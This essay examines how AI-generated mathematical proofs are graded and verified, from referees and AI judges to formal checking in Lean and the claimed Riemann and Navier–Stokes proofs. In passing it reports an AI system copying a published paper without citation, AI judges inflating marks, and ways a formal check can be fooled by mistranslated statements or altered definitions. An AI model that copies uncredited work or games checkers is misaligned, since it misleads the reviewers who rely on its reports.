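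A third of ProofCouncil's responses had negative average scores for exposition, but at most one of its responses could have failed on correctness, so reviewers must have thought at least two correct solutions were badly written. Yet four of its solutions received full marks for exposition, according to *From Solvers to Research*. Experts evidently find some of its correct proofs very clear and others poor. *From Solvers to Research* warns against combining the two batches into one success rate, since both the problems and the scoring changed.

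### What people knew about the author

First Proof's referees did not know which system had written each solution, but they knew that all the solutions came from AI systems. Their verdicts therefore can't show whether people judge a proof differently when they think a person wrote it. Testing that would mean giving the same proof to two groups and telling only one that an AI system wrote it, much as Inglis and Mejia-Ramos did with Littlewood's name.

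The second batch's referees applied a different standard from a journal's in one respect. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 2 followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz almost line by line in places, down to the labels in his diagrams, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a journal would probably have rejected a human author immediately for this. The solution passed with minor revisions because the referees graded mainly for correctness.

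### Human graders and competition problems

Much larger collections of graded AI proofs exist for competition problems. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) contains more than 5,000 proofs by language models, covering over 1,000 problems, each marked correct or incorrect by a human. When OpenAI's GPT-5 judged proofs from the corpus, it was right 90.8 per cent of the time, about as often as people were. Human graders therefore seem to misjudge about one in ten of these proofs.

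How much that matters depends on how many of the proofs are correct. In another collection, ProofBench, experts passed only 94 of 435 proofs, or about 22 per cent. Suppose a grader accepts 90 per cent of the correct proofs in ProofBench and 10 per cent of the flawed ones. She would accept about 85 correct proofs and 34 flawed ones, so more than a quarter of her accepted proofs would be flawed. These acceptance rates are invented, because an overall accuracy of 90 per cent doesn't tell us whether graders are too lenient or too strict.

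For the same reason, plain agreement can make a checker look better than it is. A program that rejected everything in ProofBench would agree with the experts 78.4 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The program that rejects everything agrees with the experts 78.4 per cent of the time, which is also the agreement expected by chance, so its κ is zero. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested three cheap AI judges on ProofBench and found κ values between 0.61 and 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement with the experts. The judges that had agreed most and least with experts on an earlier collection swapped places on ProofBench. A checker's record on one set of proofs may therefore be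 a poor guide to how it will do on the next.

The researchers also combined the three judges' verdicts. We can use the published rates to work out the numbers below, and then calculate the sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) described at the beginning.

| Rule for accepting a proof | Correct proofs accepted (of 94) | Flawed proofs accepted (of 341) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two judges accept it | 77 | 21 | 2.45 | 0.31 |
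| All three judges accept it | 55 | 7 | 2.26 | 0.91 |

Requiring all three judges to agree makes the panel stricter but no better at telling correct proofs from flawed ones. The panel accepts two-thirds fewer flawed proofs, but it also rejects 22 more correct ones.

AI judges can also be too generous. *QEDBench* (2026) found that several gave university-level proofs higher marks than human evaluators did. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick inflated the average mark by up to 0.36, a large amount given that the best proof-writing model in the study averaged 0.91 from human evaluators.

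*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the Ansatz system passed all ten problems in First Proof's second batch, including the three that no official entrant had solved. An AI verifier judged nine of the answers to be full solutions, and the tenth is a partial answer to the problem about coin tosses. These passes aren't equivalent to passes from First Proof's referees, and the human solutions had been public since June.

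### Training models to be easy to check

In a 2024 experiment, Kirchner and colleagues reported that training a language model only to get correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems made its solutions harder to check for people with limited time. Training it for legibility as well made them easier to check.

The problems were very simple by current standards, and the people checking them were not specialists reading research. First Proof's referees did see correct solutions that omitted the ideas behind them, as we might expect from models rewarded mainly for being right. But the project didn't compare systems trained in different ways, so something else may have caused the poor writing. The third batch does show that systems far more capable than those of 2024 can still write correct proofs and explain them poorly.

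### Proofs that nobody has checked

Most AI-written proofs are never checked as closely as First Proof checked its 39 solutions. If all thirty referees worked for both days of the Harvard meeting, they spent about a day and a half of expert time per solution, and no solution was longer than 12 pages. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced its ten solutions for $117. In October, GPT-6 Astra attempted ten problems for $36, and thirty reviewers again took two days to grade the batch.

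The website for Erdős's problems relies on volunteers instead, so it has a backlog of AI-written proofs that no expert has vouched for. Tao thinks many of them are probably correct, so the backlog may contain a good deal of valid mathematics that has not been accepted. Checking these proofs is also harder in one way than refereeing for First Proof, because volunteers often have no human solution to compare them with.

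AI systems could reduce the burden on reviewers by submitting fewer bad proofs. First Proof introduced negative scores partly to encourage this, and its *Third Batch* (2026) shows that Siege left some problems blank. Leaving a problem blank spares reviewers from finding the mistake in a confidently written but worthless argument, although a system that is too cautious will also hold back correct proofs.

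Tao suggests that journals could use AI tools to flag submissions with inadequate verification, missing attributions or incoherent writing before a person reads them, but he doesn't think such tools can replace human referees. On ProofBench, a filter that passed only the proofs accepted by at least two of the three AI judges would leave people 98 proofs to read instead of 435. Of those 98, 77 would be correct, but the filter would also reject 17 correct proofs.

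## Does formal verification remove the influence of taste?

A proof assistant checks every step of a formal proof in the same way, however elegant or ugly the proof is, whereas a person may read a smooth passage too quickly or give up on a tedious one. But people still choose the statement and the definitions, and they may want more from a proof than a guarantee that it is correct.

### How a proof assistant works

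Here is the earlier theorem that the sum of two odd numbers is even, written for the proof assistant Lean:

```lean
theorem odd_add_odd (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a : Nat, m = 2 * a + 1)
    (hn : ∃ b : Nat, n = 2 * b + 1) :
    ∃ k : Nat, m + n = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b + 1, by omega⟩
```

The symbol ∃ means "there exists". Everything before `:= by` is the statement that if m = 2a + 1 for some a and n = 2b + 1 for some b, then m + n = 2k for some k. The rest is the proof. The two `obtain` lines take a and b from the assumptions, and the last line gives a + b + 1 as the value of k. It uses `omega`, a tool that proves simple facts about whole numbers, for the arithmetic.

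If a bug in `omega` produced a faulty proof, Lean would reject it. The tool has to spell out every step of its proof, which a small part of Lean called the kernel then checks. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean relies on a close connection between logic and programming. The kernel treats a proof of this theorem as a program that takes m, n and the two assumptions and returns a number k, together with a proof that m + n = 2k. It checks that each piece of the program is the right kind of thing for its place, much as other software might refuse to multiply a number by a word.

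The kernel has no information about who wrote a proof or how it would strike a reader. Suppose we replace the last line with

```lean
  exact ⟨(m + n) / 2, by omega⟩
```

This uses half the total as the value of k, which works but doesn't show why the total is even. The original choice, a + b + 1, counts the pairs in the informal proof, including the one made of the two leftovers. The kernel accepts both choices, though a mathematician might well prefer the original.

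A kernel that works properly therefore rejects any formal proof that contains an error, however polished it is. The main drawback of formal verification has been the labour. Klowden and Tao estimated in March 2026 that turning an informal proof into a formal one typically takes five to ten times as long as writing the informal one, but AI systems are quickly reducing that labour.

### A formal disproof of Fermat's last theorem

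A kernel can't tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Klowden and Tao illustrate this with Fermat's last theorem, which states that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The theorem takes for granted that the natural numbers start at 1. In Lean they start at 0, so a careless translation is false, and the disproof is short:

```lean
theorem fermat_is_false :
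    ¬ ∀ n a b c : Nat, n > 2 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by
  intro h
  exact h 3 0 1 1 (by decide) (by decide)
```

Here ¬ means "not" and ∀ means "for all". The proof assumes that the translated theorem holds, then applies it to n = 3, a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1. But 0³ + 1³ = 1³, which contradicts the translated theorem. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, because the formal statement is false. Requiring a, b and c to be greater than zero would repair the translation.

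Nobody would mistake this for a refutation of Wiles, since mathematicians already know the theorem is true and can see the trick immediately. They wouldn't know the answer to an open problem, and the zero might be hard to find in a proof of several thousand lines.

A bad translation can also make a theorem too easy to prove. If the theorem's assumptions contradict each other, it is true whatever it concludes. For example, it is true that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no even primes greater than 2. Lean's conventions are consistent, but they can also change the meaning of a formula copied from a textbook. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0, and dividing by zero gives zero instead of an error.

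Such errors are especially dangerous when AI systems attempt many problems, because a wrong statement is often easier to settle than the right one. Suppose developers translate 1,000 open problems into Lean and get 50 of them wrong. Their system then settles 2 per cent of the correctly translated problems, or 19, and 40 per cent of the wrongly translated ones, or 20. The kernel accepts all 39 proofs, but more than half of them are for mistranslated problems. These numbers are invented, and Klowden and Tao don't estimate how often translations go wrong. But a low error rate among all translations doesn't guarantee a low error rate among those that come with proofs.

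### Can a neat formal statement mislead?

Formal statements are often short and use reassuring names. In January 2026, Lean users discussed an earlier attempt to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so. One member of the Lean community (2026) posted a theorem that begins like this:

```lean
theorem no_smooth_solution (problem : MillenniumProblem) :
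    ¬ ExistenceOfSmoothSolution problem
```

The English meaning of a name has no effect in Lean, so the theorem's meaning depends on how the author has defined `MillenniumProblem` and `ExistenceOfSmoothSolution`. A reader could easily take this for the solution to the famous problem, but an author can give an impossible condition a sensible name. The theorem also covers every `problem`. If those include a fluid at rest with nothing pushing it, the theorem is false under any reasonable definition of a smooth solution, because staying at rest is a smooth solution.

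A two-line theorem in familiar words is much easier to understand than the pages of definitions behind it. This ease might lead a reader to accept too quickly that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, even when the kernel has checked the proof correctly. This is only a reasonable guess, because the experiments on fluency did not use formal statements.

Authors can guard against bad definitions by proving simple facts about them. For example, a proof in Lean that a fluid at rest meets the definition of a smooth solution shows that the definition can be satisfied. Definitions in mathlib get many such tests because people have built so many theorems on them. If someone changed the definition of a prime to include 1, the number 6 would factor into primes as both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3, so the proof that every number has only one prime factorisation would fail.

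Klowden and Tao mention that someone could in theory "hack" mathematics by subtly changing key definitions in mathlib. The kernel wouldn't detect this, because it checks only whether theorems follow from the definitions it is given. Tests would expose a crude change to a definition, such as that of primes, but might miss a change that affects only unusual cases.

Taste also helps mathematicians choose definitions. López-Corona (2026) argues in *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics* that beauty and economy guide mathematicians' choice of problems, definitions and notation. Several definitions are often correct, and a simple one is easier for other people to compare with what they had in mind.

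### Checking the axioms and the kernel

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function (an input at which it equals zero), apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of ½. The zeros determine how irregularly the primes are spread out. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, which would take 197 days to read at one line per second without a break.

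The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct and discussed four things that could have gone wrong.

| Possible problem | How people checked |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is not the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, which is part of mathlib |
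| The code doesn't compile | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| The code proves some other statement | Two independent tools compared its theorem with the one in mathlib |
| The checker accepts an invalid proof | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported proof |

People also need to check the axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof, because an author can add new ones. If Alpöge had added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, the kernel would have accepted a one-line proof of it. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so this trick is easy to detect. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that Alpöge's main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also had a second, independently written kernel check the 1,484,729 declarations behind them, and it found no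 errors. Rubinstein ran his checks with another Anthropic product, Claude Code, but he published the scripts so that anyone can repeat them.

Kernels are software and can have bugs, as Lean has had, so programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages to allow independent checks. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The checkers worked on an exported copy, so any malicious code hidden in the original files could not run.

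These precautions make errors very unlikely, but not impossible. Someone has to trust whatever program checked the proofs about the checkers. The axioms might also contradict each other, in which case Lean could prove anything. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system powerful enough for ordinary mathematics can't prove its own consistency. Tao thinks we can be highly confident in the current foundations because they have survived a century of strenuous testing. This evidence comes from experience, as Tymoczko said of the computer's role in the four-colour theorem, but it is very strong.

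The Riemann proof also suggests that some experts will accept a theorem without reading its proof, let alone finding it beautiful. But the people who certified it were Lean specialists, so they were probably more willing than most to trust a formal proof.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

OpenAI had announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. The equations are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0

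Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (how thick it is) and f any outside force, such as stirring. The left side of the main equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves, and the second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. OpenAI claims that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a suitable smooth force can reach infinite speed in a finite time.

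The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements about the Navier-Stokes equations. Two are about smooth flow lasting forever and two about it breaking down. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI claims to have proved both statements about breakdown, which allow an outside force. According to OpenAI's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, its AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

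OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a 166-page written proof and a Lean version, which Gamburd puts at 616,000 lines. Lean certified a formal theorem about fluids whose motion repeats in space. It states that for every positive viscosity there are a velocity, pressure, force and region that meet a condition called `CandidateProperties`, and that no `GlobalSmoothSolution` exists for that force. To know that this settles Clay's problem, someone has to look up these terms in the code and compare them with Clay's wording. That takes more work than it did for the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement experts had already vetted in mathlib.

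The Lean check also doesn't cover the 166-page written proof. Lean's kernel would accept the formal version even if the written one contained a false step that the formal version avoided. A reader who knows that a computer has checked "the proof" might trust the written version more than she should.

Gamburd wrote his essay shortly after the announcement, when nobody had publicly said they had read the whole written proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but added "if the result holds up to further scrutiny". Given what Lean checks, the most useful scrutiny would be of the statement and its definitions.

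A formal proof alone doesn't meet the Clay Mathematics Institute's standard for awarding the Millennium Prize for the Navier-Stokes problem. The rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to have won general acceptance among mathematicians, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains. OpenAI has said that it doesn't intend to claim the prize. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) still referred to "claims" of a solution in December. The update acknowledged that formal verification was much less developed when the institute wrote the rules, but stood by their principles, which concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

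On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can break down in the version of the problem with no outside force. Hindustan Times reported that the two had not yet released a file of numerical data needed for a key step, so mathematicians couldn't fully check the paper, though it was written for them to read. They could fully check the formal part of the other proof, even though that proof was much longer and perhaps nobody had read it.

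### Is a correct proof enough?

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that a proof's formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to have epistemic value. They call a proof formally correct if someone could translate it into a formal system. A proof has epistemic value if it does what mathematicians need proofs to do, which includes giving them new methods and ideas as well as reasons to believe a theorem.

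They are arguing against what philosophers call the Standard View, that an informal proof works because a corresponding formal proof exists, at least in principle. The logician Jeremy Avigad holds that an informal statement is a theorem exactly when its formal counterpart has a formal derivation. Another defender, Jody Azzouni, thinks the view explains why mathematicians usually agree about which proofs are correct, since they are all responding to the same fact. But even in Avigad's version, people first have to agree that the formal statement expresses the informal one.

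Weatherall and Wolfson argue that most good arguments can be formalised because logicians designed formal systems to capture the arguments that mathematicians already thought were good. They treat an argument's resistance to formalisation as a warning that it differs from reasoning that has worked before, but they deny that formal correctness is what gives formalisable arguments their value.

Weatherall and Wolfson use a thought experiment by the philosopher Yehuda Rav to show why correctness might not be sufficient. Rav imagined an oracle that could say whether any mathematical statement is true. He thought it would be a disaster for mathematics, because mathematicians develop new methods and concepts by searching for proofs. Weatherall and Wolfson also argue that correctness isn't necessary, since some failed proofs turned out to be exceptionally valuable. Kempe's failed proof of the four-colour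 theorem fits this description, because Heawood and later Appel and Haken built on its method.

These arguments are convincing about a proof's value but matter less to whether mathematicians accept it. Kempe's ideas were fruitful but didn't give anyone a good enough reason to rely on his theorem. Weatherall and Wolfson acknowledge that some supporters of the Standard View could agree with them, because the view may only be about what justifies belief in a theorem. They also claim that a formal proof is generally not what justifies mathematicians in believing a theorem. The Riemann hypothesis now looks like an exception, since no person had read all of Alpöge's argument when the Lean specialists declared their confidence in it.

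Gamburd is more worried about this kind of acceptance. He distinguishes a demonstration, which lets a person see why a theorem is true, from a certificate, which makes the theorem certain without showing anyone why. He fears that mathematicians will come to accept theorems on the authority of Lean and the companies that own the AI systems. Mathematicians already rely on many results they have never checked, but Gamburd compares such a result to a promissory note, because anyone with the right training could work through the proof. He argues that an unreadable certificate, by contrast, has to be taken on faith.

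This difference is real, but Gamburd overstates the companies' authority. OpenAI and Alpöge both published their Lean code, and anyone can check it with software that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wrote. Mathematicians can therefore confirm that the proofs are correct without trusting either company, though they may need the companies' help to understand them.

### From a solution to a textbook

Tao describes problem solving as a sequence of five stages: mathematicians solve a problem, verify the solution, explain it clearly, digest and accept it as a community, and make it part of the definitive theory of their field. By "accept" he means that other mathematicians use the result in their own work, beyond treating it as correct. He arrives at these stages by asking what would go wrong if people aimed for less. Counting only solutions would produce many wrong ones, and requiring verification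 as well could still leave correct proofs that nobody understands.

Proof assistants mainly help with the second stage, but taste matters most in the last, when mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, connect it with related results and replace its first proof with what Tao calls its "right proof". A kernel accepts a clumsy first proof as well as the right one, so it can't be used to identify the right one. Tao considers the last stage the slowest, the most valuable and the least suited to AI.

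He expects AI-generated proofs to pile up at every stage. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, only some of which included formal proofs. Suppose an expert needs two hours to confirm that a formal statement matches the claim in a manuscript. Even if all 722 had formal proofs, checking them would take her about 36 weeks of full-time work, not counting any time spent trying to understand the arguments.

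Readers have to judge the manuscripts without formal proofs by reading the text, and these manuscripts may be less reliable than the others. A proof might lack a formal version because mathlib doesn't yet contain the definitions it needs, or because the proof has a gap that nobody could fill.

Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would consider a proof incomplete if no human could properly explain it, even if a computer had verified it. Alpöge might not pass this test yet, since he admits to presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". But a mathematician could follow Tao's rule and still rely on the theorem. Many published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a correct formal proof of the hypothesis establishes those results whether or not anyone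 can explain the proof.

### Pairing formal and readable proofs

Formal and readable proofs can make up for each other's weaknesses. The Leiden Declaration, a set of recommendations on AI and mathematics that the International Mathematical Union endorsed in 2026, asks authors to provide formal proofs where feasible and appropriate, to make reviewing easier. If a kernel checks the individual steps, a referee has more time to judge whether the paper explains its ideas well. Klowden and Tao imagine that authors might one day use a language model to produce both a readable explanation and a formal proof of a step, instead of writing "by standard arguments".

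The readable version can take much longer to produce. Rubinstein is using several AI systems to write an account of the Riemann proof in the style of ordinary number theory. His 265-page draft of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis mainly from one inequality, which it reduces to 13 further hypotheses without proving any of them outright. But Buckmaster explained the main ideas of his and Alpöge's earlier work on fluids to Tao in a half-hour phone call, according to Gamburd. Buckmaster and Alpöge had also used AI and Lean, so these tools don't have to make a proof hard to explain.

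López-Corona argues that people need this kind of understanding to take responsibility for a result. Someone should be able to reconstruct the decisive reasoning, diagnose a serious error and withdraw the claim if necessary. Otherwise human oversight is only a formality. This standard is hard to meet for a proof of 17 million lines, although he allows a team to divide the work.

A readable proof can also expose a mistake in the formal statement. If an AI system produced a disproof of Fermat's last theorem in thousands of lines of Lean, an expert might take days to find the mistake. If the system also explained its argument in English, she could read "let a = 0" and see immediately that it had solved the wrong problem.
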